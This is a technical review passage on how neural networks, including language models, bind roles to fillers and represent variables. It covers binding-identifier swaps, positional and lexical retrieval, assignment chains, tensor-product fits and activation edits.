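Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, mainly studied LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. A typical prompt states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair of person and country an abstract label, a *binding identifier*, and adds it to the activations for both. The model would then answer a question about Bob by retrieving the country with his identifier.

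For person e and country a in pair number k, the proposal is

activation of the person = f(e) + b(k)

activation of the country = g(a) + c(k)

The first term depends only on the word, and the second only on the pair. Each identifier therefore consists of two vectors, b(k) for the person and c(k) for the country, which can differ.

Suppose the first two numbers in a country's activation hold the identifier and the last two hold the country. France, in the first pair, is (1, 0, 2, 0), and Thailand, in the second, is (0, 1, 0, 2). The second identifier minus the first is (−1, 1, 0, 0). Adding this difference to France's activation gives (0, 1, 2, 0), and subtracting it from Thailand's gives (1, 0, 0, 2). France now has the second identifier, which is Bob's, so the model should say that Bob lives in Paris.

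In a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions hold the identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference by averaging activations over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They did the same for the people, then swapped the identifiers and scored the answers against the original text:

| Identifiers swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
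|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

With two countries to choose from, a score near zero means the model nearly always gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of identifiers restored the original matches, and adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The same difference vector worked for many names and countries, so these identifiers pass both the constant-difference and the exchange tests of filler invariance. They also carried over between tasks, though less well to some than others. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, the model scored 88% with identifiers estimated from the same task, 80% with ones from a task about fruits, 71% with ones from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47% with ones from short biographies. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering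 task where the model binds differently, so the mechanism isn't universal. Li and Webb have since applied a similar swap to models trained from scratch.

The researchers also altered the model's position information so that the two people's activations appeared to swap positions in the text. The answers hardly changed, which suggests that the model matches identifiers rather than positions. But it may still assign the identifiers in order, so that one means "first pair" and the next "second pair".

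Blends of two identifiers also worked as identifiers, as long as the two pairs' identifiers were far enough apart. Accuracy fell towards 50% when they were close together, whereas neighbouring addresses in a computer are no easier to confuse than distant ones.

### Position, name or answer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 pairs, rather than two or three, and found that models retrieve a bound item in three ways. In a four-pair example of the method, the original prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers took the activation at the last position of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and patched it into the original run.

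| Mechanism | What the patched activation specifies | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The item "pie" | Pie |

In the *reflexive* mechanism, the model must identify the answer before it can point to it, because a token can't attend to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the model computes the activation at "Tim" before the one at "tea", so the activation at "Tim" can't record that he loves tea. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search the names for one marked with "tea". An earlier step has to identify which name goes with "tea" and pass on a pointer to that name.

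To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original text. Patching at the usual layer did not make the model output "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did, because the model had retrieved the word by then.

In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position correctly predicted only about 20% of the answers after patching, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The model compensated with the lexical mechanism when the item to be retrieved came last in its group, and with the reflexive mechanism when the item came first. This mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

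They summarised it in an equation for the score of the item in group i:

score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that is greatest for groups in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w₂ and w₃ also vary with the group. The equation's predictions averaged 0.95 for similarity to those of Gemma 2 2B, where 1 means identical. A version that put all its weight on group p scored 0.44, slightly worse than one that weighted all groups equally.

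That comparison understates how useful position is. A bell curve for position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group the question asked for, so much of the improvement comes from letting the position signal blur. If the identifiers encode order and become crowded in a long list, the blur also fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that similar identifiers are hard to tell apart. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) has since looked for these signals in the vectors that attention heads compare, and reports locating binding features there in two models.

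The three mechanisms depart from filler invariance in different ways. The positional signal is the same whoever is in the second pair, but the model retrieves "the thing Ann loves" less reliably by position when Ann is in the middle of the list, even though her place doesn't affect the meaning. The lexical mechanism uses Ann's name as the address, much as a program looks up x by its name. But if the names are vectors, similar names should be easier to confuse than dissimilar ones. The reflexive mechanism departs furthest because its pointer specifies the value itself, unlike the pointer that Yang and colleagues' retrieval heads follow, and is therefore useless in a text where Ann loves something else.

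Relying on position can also prevent a model from handling longer lists. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on lists of coloured shapes, each linked to an item, and asked for the item that went with a colour. It was perfect on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest in its training, but averaged 37.2% on longer ones, and patching showed that it was matching positions. After further training that included images, where shapes have no fixed order, it matched content instead and scored 69.5% on longer text lists. Buzeta and colleagues call this content matching "symbolic", while Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the same mechanism "lexical". "Symbolic" fits in that the mechanism works wherever the item is in the list, but the model still uses one of the fillers, the colour, to find the item.

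### Following a chain of assignments

In computer programs, the value of a variable can be another variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on programs of this kind. A shortened example is:

b = 8

q = b

z = q

#z:

The last line is a question about the value of z, which is 8. The real programs had 16 assignments and a question. Answering it took one to four steps, and other chains of assignments served as distractors.

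The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer had to be a digit, and got about 12% right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it had begun to choose the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because longer chains tend to start near the top of a program. Accuracy later jumped again, to 99%, and ended above 99.9%. Five more runs with different random starting weights went through the same phases.

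To see how the final model found the answer, the researchers ran the program again with the 8 changed to another digit, then patched activations from that run into the original run, one position at a time. In most programs, the digit's influence moved along the chain. In the example, it would pass from the first line to the "b" on the right of the second, then to the "q" on the right of the third, and finally to the question. Attention heads in layers 6 to 9 moved it, and one head handled both the second and third steps, so the model did not use a separate mechanism for each of those two steps.

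The model also kept digits and variable names in different parts of its activations. Swapping only the digit part between two programs produced the predicted answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. When the researchers left a tenth of the variable-digit combinations out of training, the model handled the missing combinations just as well. This is good evidence that it did not store a separate response for each combination.

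However, the model kept using its early shortcut. If the answer was on the first line, it usually sent that digit straight to the end of the program without following the chain. Wu and colleagues showed this by varying the program's length, since testing only 16-line programs would not have revealed it. The model remained accurate at many lengths when the answer was on the second line or later, but when the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines.

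The general mechanism also worked on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer came after the first two lines. The model has fewer than 13 layers, so it can't be using a new layer for each step. Even in some four-step programs, the researchers could trace the digit only partway, so their account of long chains is incomplete.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) offers an explanation for why such abilities appear late and suddenly. In its small transformer, attention first concentrated on signs such as "=" and ";", which are frequent and easy to predict. If a sign's match score exceeds the right variable's by g, the variable receives an attention weight of about e⁻ᵍ, and the training signal for that match shrinks in proportion. For g = 5, the weight is about 0.007. As attention shifted from the signs to the variables, accuracy rose. This can't fully explain the results for Wu and colleagues'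 model, whose long plateau came from a shortcut that picked digits from the first two lines.

In real programs, names like "total" or "i" reveal what a variable is for. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), Vasson, Ognev and colleagues sorted variables from 126,926 files of ordinary code by their job, such as adding up a total or keeping the best value so far. Probes on five models ranked a variable with a given job above a similar one without it about 91% of the time, and replacing the names with neutral ones lowered this by less than two percentage points. But when an edit changed a variable's job, the probes still assigned the old one in about 70% of cases. Vasson and colleagues also altered the models' activations along directions meant to change a variable's job, but this often broke the program. When they counted only changes that left a working program, these directions had no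 clear advantage over random ones. The models therefore have information about how a variable behaves, but the study provides little evidence of a separate component that controls it.

### A count that changes

Alice's country and Ann's drink stay the same throughout the text, but a program can also update a variable, for example by adding 1 to a count. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) looked for such a count in networks that had not been taught numerals. Each network saw between 1 and 20 items followed by a signal, and had to produce the same number of responses and then stop. Training left out 4, 9, 14 and 17, but the networks still solved the task with over 99% accuracy.

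One simple program for the task adds 1 to a count for each item, subtracts 1 for each response and stops at zero. To test whether a recurrent network worked this way, the researchers used a search procedure to find the part of its memory vector that best matched the count, then replaced that part with the same part from another sequence. If a network with three responses left uses this program, replacing its count with seven should make it produce seven more responses. In networks given different tokens for items and responses, the results of these replacements fit the single-count program better than a program with two separate counts.

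The swaps were less reliable when the counts were large or far apart. People also find large numbers harder to compare, but a digital counter would not show this pattern. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variable "graded" or "symbol-like". They caution that both the network and the search procedure were trained on small counts more often, since every sequence that reaches 20 passes through 1, 2 and 3. This difference in training may explain some of the pattern.

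A small change to the task, using the same token for items and responses, altered the result. No rotation of the memory vector then separated out a count that the researchers could swap reliably. A more flexible mapping did, with over 95% success, but it fitted the two-count program equally well. The researchers could therefore use it to control the network, but not to determine which program the network was closer to.

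Transformers with two layers solved the task without storing a count. At every step, they processed the whole sequence again, in effect adding 1 for each item and subtracting 1 for each response. After three items and one response, a recurrent network has reduced its count from 3 to 2, while the transformer calculates 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 from the full sequence. Replacing the transformer's latest activation with one from another sequence did not change how many responses it produced. Grant and colleagues proved that a transformer without enough attention layers has to recompute in this way. Good performance on a task with changing values is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps a variable and updates its value.

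### Letters with no fixed meaning

All these tasks state each value directly or let the network count it. In algebra, the reader may have to work out what a letter stands for from the equations it appears in. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on equations from *finite groups*, which are finite sets with an operation that obeys certain laws, like addition on a clock. They reassigned the letters to the elements for each sequence, so a letter that stood for 1 in one sequence could stand for 5 in the next. The model had to complete an equation such as "bc =" using the earlier equations in the sequence.

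The model was nearly perfect even when neither "bc" nor "cb" had occurred earlier, and also on eight-element groups that were absent from training. The researchers found that it used several methods. It copied the answer when the same equation, or one with the two letters reversed, had already occurred. If "dc = c" had shown that d leaves other elements unchanged, the model could complete "dp =" with "p". One attention head raised the scores of both d and p, and another lowered the score of d.

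The model could also find an answer by ruling out the others. For example, if a group has the elements a, b and c, and "ba = b" and "bb = c", then "bc" must be a, because combining b with different elements always gives different results. The model tracked which letters belonged together and which ones the earlier equations had ruled out. When the researchers isolated the information about which letters belonged together in the activations and swapped it between sequences, the model gave the predicted answer 99.8% of the time.

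The model couldn't have learned these methods as facts about particular letters, because the letters change meaning in every sequence, so the methods are a strong case of filler invariance. They differ from looking up a value, though, because the model can apply them without working out which element b stands for. The model scored only about 60% on problems that required chaining several equations together by the associative law, (xy)z = x(yz). We might expect it to do better on these if it had first identified every element and then calculated. The copying head also made errors because it usually promoted whatever letter it attended to, even in groups where "kc" and "ck" have different answers.

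### How close is this to looking up a value?

The transformer that follows assignments is the nearest match. It keeps names and values in separate parts of its activations, handles new combinations of them, and uses some of the same heads for successive steps. But a computer running such a program also has a complete record of its variables at each line. Wu and colleagues looked for such a record in their model, using linear probes at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes found the right value for only 31% of the assigned variables and got the whole record right 9% of the time. The information could be spread over several positions or have a form that a linear probe can't read. The patching results suggest a simpler explanation, that the model mostly carries forward the values it may need and leaves the rest in the text, where attention can still reach them.

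Retrieval also gets worse as the number of bindings grows. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave open models lists of pairs, then distracting text, then a question about one pair. They measured the number of pairs at which accuracy fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance. For the Pythia models, an older family, this number was between three and six, and increasing the size from 410 million to 12 billion parameters made little difference. The median was three pairs for models with pre-2023 training methods and 16 for newer ones.

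These limits aren't fixed. Buzeta and colleagues found that after reading 400 statements about where people live, Qwen3-VL models could still answer about 98% of simple questions about them. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that recall declined gradually, whereas a computer's memory keeps every value intact until it runs out of space. We would expect a gradual decline if bindings interfere with one another, but the curve they fitted to the data is smooth by construction.

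Tracking bindings is harder when one word belongs to two relations. If Alice prepares the food and Bob eats it, adding both people's identifiers to "food" would not record who prepares it and who eats it. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that open models struggle to encode two bindings on one token, while frontier models manage it. Among other explanations, it suggests that frontier models may use a separate slot on the token for each relation, or move one binding to a neighbouring token. Either would bring these models closer to a memory with distinct addresses, but both explanations are still conjectures.

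On this evidence, trained networks look up values, and in several cases the address is largely independent of the value it points to. The same models also use position, the filler's identity and shortcuts from early in training, and which of these they use depends on where the item is. The classical view would fit better if the models always used one procedure, as would pattern matching if they had a separate response for each combination. The mixture is closest to the approximate-symbol view, although some errors come from using a different method rather than an inexact version of the right one.

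## Can a role-filler equation replace a network's own representations?

Patching a binding identifier tests only one part of an activation, whereas McCoy and colleagues try to account for the whole vector. They write an equation that builds the vector from roles and fillers, then replace the network's own vector with the equation's output. If the network still answers correctly, the equation captures the information about the input that the network needs for that task.

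### Fitting the equation

The method, which they call DISCOVER, is based on tensor product codes. If an input has the fillers f₁, f₂ and so on in the roles r₁, r₂ and so on, the equation predicts the activation

h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The matrix W and the vector b, which are the same for every input, are included because a network could store the same structure in a stretched or rotated form. Suppose a code for pairs of letters lists the first letter and then the second, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3. CA is then (3, 1) and AC is (1, 3). A network might instead store the sum and the difference of the two numbers, which gives (4, 2) for CA and (4, −2) for AC. Neither number now represents a single letter, but the difference between the codes is unimportant because a later layer can easily undo the change.

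The researchers first decide which roles and fillers each input contains. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the equation's predictions as close as possible to the network's own vectors. The researchers then feed predictions for new inputs to the rest of the network, which they leave unchanged, and count how often it produces the whole correct output.

They first applied this to the recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. Its encoder stores up to six letters in 64 numbers for the decoder. All ten copies of the network scored 100% on new lists. The fillers are obviously the letters, but the network could record their positions in several ways, so McCoy and colleagues compared five *role schemes*:

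| Role scheme | Role of Z in Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Third | 6 |
| Right-to-left | Second from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | Third from the left and second from the right | 21 |
| Neighbour-based | Between M and C | 729 |
| Bag of words | Present | 1 |

With bidirectional roles, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did badly, which makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) had introduced the method with a similar network that reversed digits. For that network, right-to-left roles scored 99%, left-to-right roles 6%, neighbour-based roles 18% and a bag of words 0%.

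The bag of words fails because it ignores order and gives Q M Z and Z M Q the same vector. The neighbour-based scheme usually contains enough information to reconstruct the list, although it can't distinguish A A B A A A from A A A B A A. Its main problem is that "Z between M and C" has to make the same contribution to the vector wherever it occurs. Z is third in Q M Z C but second in M Z C. If the network records positions, it encodes Z differently in the two lists, and no choice of vectors lets the equation match both encodings.

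A good fit is informative even though the equation has many adjustable numbers, because a recurrent network's design doesn't guarantee the relations that the equation requires. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four network designs, including MLPs and transformers, each trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists. Bidirectional roles averaged 97.3% in the worst of the 12 settings and over 99% in the others. The 729 neighbour-based roles did worse than the 21 bidirectional ones in every setting. A bag of words worked fairly well when the task was to put the letters in alphabetical order, because their original order didn't matter. These networks apparently encode structure mainly when their task requires it.

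### What a full stop contains

A language model has a vector for each token, so it's less obvious which one the equation should predict. McCoy and colleagues chose the full stop's vector because it is the first that can draw on the complete sentence. They studied seven open models and trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the text from that vector alone. It always reconstructed sentences like "The spy helped the poet" correctly, and it typically reproduced over 85% of noun lists and over half of more complex sentences word for word.

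The researchers then gave this transformer the equation's vectors. For the simple sentences, the roles subject, verb and object produced perfect reconstructions. For lists, 12 bidirectional roles did about as well as the model's own vectors, and clearly better than 301 roles that identified each word by the one before it.

In the complex sentences, bidirectional roles worked better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers trained the transformer to output a parse. The full stop's vector therefore has roles and fillers, but the roles are mostly word positions. A model could have a largely filler-invariant code for "fourth word from the left" without having one for "subject".

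This is still more structure than older systems had. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues found in 2018 that a bag of words was a fairly good approximation of most of the four sentence encoders they examined.

The equation reproduces a language model's vectors less closely than it reproduces their effects. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted it to the vectors for full stops after simple sentences. It accounted for over 60% of the variation in three language models, compared with over 90% in models built to represent whole sentences. The unexplained variation in the language models may be noise, or it may help them with other tasks, such as predicting the next sentence. Someone who holds the pattern-matching view could look for content effects there.

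### Letting the language model answer

A separate transformer did the reconstruction, so these results don't show that the language models themselves use the structure. To test this, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, solve problems using the equation's vectors. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting English sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions.

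The researchers fitted one equation for each of 25 layers. In every layer, they used the equation's output to replace the vector at each position where the input could vary from problem to problem. In the most successful role scheme, each vector represents its own token and all the earlier ones, and each role combines the position of the represented token with the position of the vector. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" includes "spy" in a role that means "subject noun, as represented at the object noun". Schemes that put only one token in each vector did worse.

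With its own vectors, GPT-OSS answered 76% of the syllogisms correctly and at least 94% of the problems in each of the other tasks. With the equation's vectors, its average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of these figures, and the largest gap was in arithmetic. For 7 + −6 * 3, the equation adds a separate contribution from each number and has no term for the product of −6 and 3. The model must therefore be able to compute the product from the substituted vectors while it generates its answer.

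### Who finds the roles?

In these experiments, a program written by the researchers assigns the roles. In arithmetic, one role is roughly "the second digit, with a minus sign, in an expression that so far contains only a plus". The equation specifies how to turn such a description into a vector. GPT-OSS has to compute the description without that program, and McCoy and colleagues don't try to explain how it does so.

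A successful scheme includes the information the network uses, but it can also contain distinctions the network doesn't make. For example, if a network recorded only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles would still fit it perfectly, because the equation could use the same vector for every role that is third from the left, whatever its position from the right. To find the smallest adequate scheme, researchers would have to remove distinctions until accuracy fell, which McCoy and colleagues did not attempt.

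Researchers can also let a second network find the roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues did this in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), for a recurrent network that could carry out SCAN commands. Their best hand-designed scheme scored 44%. The learned roles scored 94.8% when a word could blend several roles, and 92.4% when each word had exactly one.

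The learned roles were interpretable. One occurred only with the word "and", and another only in commands containing "after". Two more marked the last word before "after" and the last word of the part that follows it, where "twice" or "thrice" would be. Few people would have guessed this scheme, so the failure of a hand-made scheme doesn't show that a network lacks roles.

### Editing one part

If the equation is right, researchers should be able to change one role-filler pair without affecting the others. Soulos and colleagues introduced this kind of edit and called it *constituent surgery*. They changed their network's representation of "jump opposite left" into one for "jump around left" by subtracting the vector for "opposite" in its role and adding the vector for "around" in the same role.

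McCoy and colleagues did the same in GPT-OSS. Given −2 + 3 * −4, the model should answer −14. To replace the 3 with an 8, they changed each affected activation h to

h′ = h − W(f₃ ⊗ r) + W(f₈ ⊗ r)

where r is the role of the 3 at that position and layer. The answer should then be −34, since 8 × −4 is −32. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

An edit can also keep the filler and change its role. The model had to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. The researchers subtracted "polite" in the role of object adjective and added it in the role of subject adjective, so the model should answer "The polite economists stop the tourists". This type of edit succeeded 98% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, the average success rate was 90.3%.

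When the researchers edited only the vector at the token itself, leaving its traces at later tokens unchanged, changing a filler usually worked almost as well as before, but changing a role became much less reliable. In GPT-OSS, a word's identity is therefore fairly local to its own token, while information about its role is spread over several positions.

These edits could simply be moving words to new places in a line. To check, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences like these:

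- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, "popular" can move from fifth place to eighth, where it describes the librarian. In the first sentence it becomes part of the object, and in the second it moves from the object into the "behind" phrase. If only word order matters, an edit made for one sentence should also work on the other. With phrases like "behind the tutor", edits made for the same kind of sentence succeeded at least 94% of the time, and edits made for the other kind succeeded at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops", edits made for the other kind succeeded up to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS therefore uses grammatical roles in these tasks, but in some sentences an edit that matches only the word order still often works.

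*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) used probes to find a similar structure in a transformer that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The paper treats the 64 squares as roles and "own piece", "opponent's piece" and "empty" as fillers. A probe with one vector per square and one per filler read the board with 99% accuracy. It had only 58% as many parameters as a set of separate probes for each square, which were also 99% accurate. Most of that saving is automatic, because only the differences between a square's three scores matter, and two directions per square can express them. Replacing one role-filler product in the activations changed the model's predicted moves in the way Othello's rules require, but edits based on the separate probes worked as well.

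### Leaving out combinations

Edits can succeed without shared roles because the equation is flexible enough to fit very different codes. It can reproduce an additive code, in which the role and the filler each contribute a vector. If every filler vector and every role vector ends in a 1, their product includes a copy of each, and W can keep these copies and discard the rest. The equation can also reproduce a pair code, in which each combination of filler and role has its own vector. If each filler and each role has its own unit, W can assign any vector to each combination. Subtracting "3 in second place" and adding "8 in second place" would then work even if the two vectors had nothing in common.

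McCoy and colleagues therefore left certain pairs out when they fitted the equation. In the letter experiments, these included A in first place, C in third and D in fourth. The network had trained on all these pairs and had a vector for each. If the network builds these vectors from reusable parts, the equation can predict the one for "C in third place" from C in other places and other letters in third place, but it can't if the network stores each pair separately.

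To know how well the equation could do without shared roles, take the list A M C D Q W. The equation knows where M, Q and W go. That leaves A, C and D for three empty places. There are three choices for the first place, two for the next and one for the last, so 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, of which one is correct. With n missing pairs, the chance of guessing correctly is

1 / n!

or 1/2 for two pairs, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. This baseline is generous, because it assumes that the decoder already knows which letters are left over. For one missing pair it is 100%, so only lists with two or more missing pairs can reveal shared roles.

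The researchers checked the test on two networks whose codes they had designed, one using tensor products and the other a random vector for each role-filler pair. With no pairs missing, the equation fitted both well, which confirms that a good fit alone can't show that roles are shared. With pairs missing, it succeeded on the tensor-product network and failed completely on the other.

Among the trained letter networks, average accuracy on lists with several missing pairs was well above the baseline in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the transformer that interleaved lists. The full stops in all seven language models also passed, except in some models' first layers. For GPT-OSS, accuracy on problems with two missing pairs was:

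| Task | Accuracy (baseline 50%) |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 94% |
| Python programs | 100% |
| Passive | 100% |
| Present tense | 100% |
| Questions | 100% |

These figures come from problems that the researchers also used to tune the fitting procedure, so they may be slightly optimistic. In the final test, arithmetic was again the only task on which the results didn't clearly beat the baseline.

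The tuning concerned a penalty that discourages the equation from using more dimensions than it needs, and therefore from treating every pair as a special case. For full stops in three language models, accuracy with five missing pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it, against a baseline below 1%. The penalty can't produce this effect by creating a relationship between vectors that the network stores independently. It only makes the equation more likely to use a relationship that exists.

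The arithmetic result is worse than it looks, because swapping the two numbers in a product doesn't change the answer, so guessing correctly is easier than the baseline assumes. Yet when no pairs were missing, editing a number worked 97.8% of the time. GPT-OSS may encode a digit differently in each position, in which case the successful edits relied on vectors specific to each combination of digit and position. It's also possible that the equation was fitted to too little data, since there are only ten digits and the researchers left three of them out of each position, whereas the sentence tasks have many more nouns. McCoy and colleagues also point out that noise can cause a failure, so falling short of the baseline doesn't prove that a network lacks shared roles.

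### Structure without generalisation

The withheld-pair test is the best evidence so far that trained networks reuse roles across fillers. But it only shows how a network encodes combinations from its own training data, not what it would do with a new one. The networks that Kim and Linzen trained often failed when "hedgehog" appeared in a new role. If networks build their vectors from roles and fillers, why do they so often fail on new combinations?

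McCoy and colleagues suggest an answer based on word2vec, an older system that learned one vector for each word. In a well-known example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was close to the vector for "queen". Later work questioned how well such sums hold. But even if they do, training still has to adjust each word's own entry, because word2vec is a lookup table. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would never have moved its vector to the right place, however orderly the other vectors were.

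A network could learn roles in a similar way. Training might shape its vector for "hedgehog as subject" to match those of other subjects, but never lead it to develop a suitable vector for "hedgehog as object". The equation could then predict a vector that the network couldn't produce. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, such a network would not be systematic.

McCoy and colleagues leave open whether this explains failures in networks more complex than a lookup table. A transformer uses the same weights for every word, so what it learns about one object should help it with another. A large language model has also been trained on most common words in most common roles, so the problem might rarely appear.

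To find out, researchers could leave the same pairs out of both the network's training and the equation's. They could then give the decoder the vector that the equation predicts for "hedgehog as object". If the decoder handled it correctly, the problem would be in how the network builds its representation. If not, the later steps would also depend on which combinations were in the network's training data.

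### Better than the original

McCoy and colleagues think their results support the approximate-symbol view. They believe the equation works too well for symbols to be only a loose description of what the networks do. But edits to GPT-OSS succeeded only 90.3% of the time, so the model doesn't use its internal symbols exactly as a symbol system would. This second argument is weaker because the edits used estimated vectors. Errors in the estimates may have caused some of the failures, and those failures would occur even in a network with exact symbols.

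Their most interesting evidence comes from the full stops after complex sentences. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, the separate transformer reconstructed 71% of the sentences from the model's own vectors but 96% from the equation's imitations, even though it had trained only on the model's own vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors contain a role-filler structure with some noise, that the transformer learned to rely on this structure, and that the equation supplied a cleaner version of it.

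However, the comparison isn't quite equal, because the equation receives the exact words and positions for every sentence, whereas GPT-OSS has to gather them from earlier tokens and may lose some. A classicist could therefore say that the model's code is exact and its errors come from imperfect memory. The errors would support the approximate-symbol view in particular only if they depended on how similar the role vectors are. McCoy and colleagues haven't settled whether the deviations are just noise or help networks deal with the less regular parts of language. They studied only tasks that a simple symbolic program could solve perfectly, where such deviations would have little use.

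## Do symbol-like mechanisms come from the architecture or the data?

Nobody designed GPT-OSS to contain role-filler codes or Llama3-70B to contain abstraction heads, so they must have come from either the networks' general architecture or their training data. If the architecture is responsible, a classicist can say that engineers had already built in part of a symbol system. Otherwise, a fairly general learner could acquire something like symbols from experience.

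### A controller that never sees the images

In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) built the separation between roles and fillers into their network. An encoder turns each image into a vector. A recurrent network, the controller, produces the answer but never receives these vectors. The two parts connect only through a memory, where each row pairs an image's vector (the value) with a vector the controller writes (the key). The network searches the values and retrieves keys, the reverse of a transformer.

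When a new image arrives, the network computes the dot product of the image's vector with each stored image vector. It then averages the stored keys, giving more weight to keys whose image vectors match better, and passes the average to the controller along with a number that indicates how good the matches were.

Suppose the images are a dog, a cat and the same dog again, with the dog encoded as (3, 0) and the cat as (0, 3). The second dog image has a dot product of 9 with the first and 0 with the cat, which the network converts into weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001. The controller therefore gets back almost exactly the key it wrote for the first image. If a plane is encoded as (0, 3) and a car as (3, 0), the sequence plane, car, plane gives the same dot products, so the controller can't distinguish the two sequences. Training determines which keys the controller writes, and these keys are the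 "emergent symbols" of the title.

The researchers used 100 images of different written characters. They withheld some of them from training and tested the network only on those. In one task, the network had to say whether two images were the same. In another, it had to choose which of two pairs had the same relation, same or different, as a third pair. A third task showed three images in one row and two of them in the next, and asked for the missing one. The last was a visual identity-rule task with the patterns ABA, ABB and AAA and four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on that task was:

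| Images withheld | Memory network | Transformer | Recurrent network without a memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| 85 | 99.9% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| 95 | 99.2% | 67.1% | 62.5% |

With 95 images withheld, the memory network scored 99.7% on the missing-image task, compared with 32.1% for the transformer, and 95.0% on matching pairs, compared with 79.8%. After training on only two images, which allow four problems, the memory network could tell same from different perfectly.

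Memory alone was not enough to achieve this. A network with a single undivided memory, whose controller did see the image vectors, scored 64.9% on identity rules with 95 images withheld. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020) also attributes the success to the separation. Webb and colleagues found that in the missing-image task, the keys for the first, second and third images were each nearly the same for new images as for training images. In effect, the controller had learned a code for each position that didn't depend on what the image showed.

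The results depended on the separation and also on a step that rescales each image's vector relative to the others in the same problem. Without this step, the memory network performed at chance on the same-or-different task, even with no images withheld, and scored 62.0% on the missing-image task with 95 withheld. It still scored 95.2% on identity rules. The other networks generally benefited from the step too, so it doesn't explain the memory network's advantage.

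### From keys to comparisons

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, generalise the idea. A *relational bottleneck* is any mechanism that lets only the relations between inputs reach the later stages of a network. The simplest example is CoRelNet, which compares every pair of items and passes on only the table of results. If a match scores 1 and a mismatch 0, the tables are:

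ABA: [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 0], [1, 0, 1]]

ABB: [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 1], [0, 1, 1]]

Boix-Adserà and colleagues used the same kind of table to explain how a transformer can handle unseen symbols.

*On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) reports that CoRelNet generalised better than the memory network, although it writes no keys. For these tasks, comparisons were enough without learned symbols. The network also has to encode both items being compared in the same way, so that identical items get a high score from the start. When the researchers let it learn a separate encoding for each side, it no longer generalised well. The design therefore supplied sameness, the relation that distinguishes ABA from ABB.

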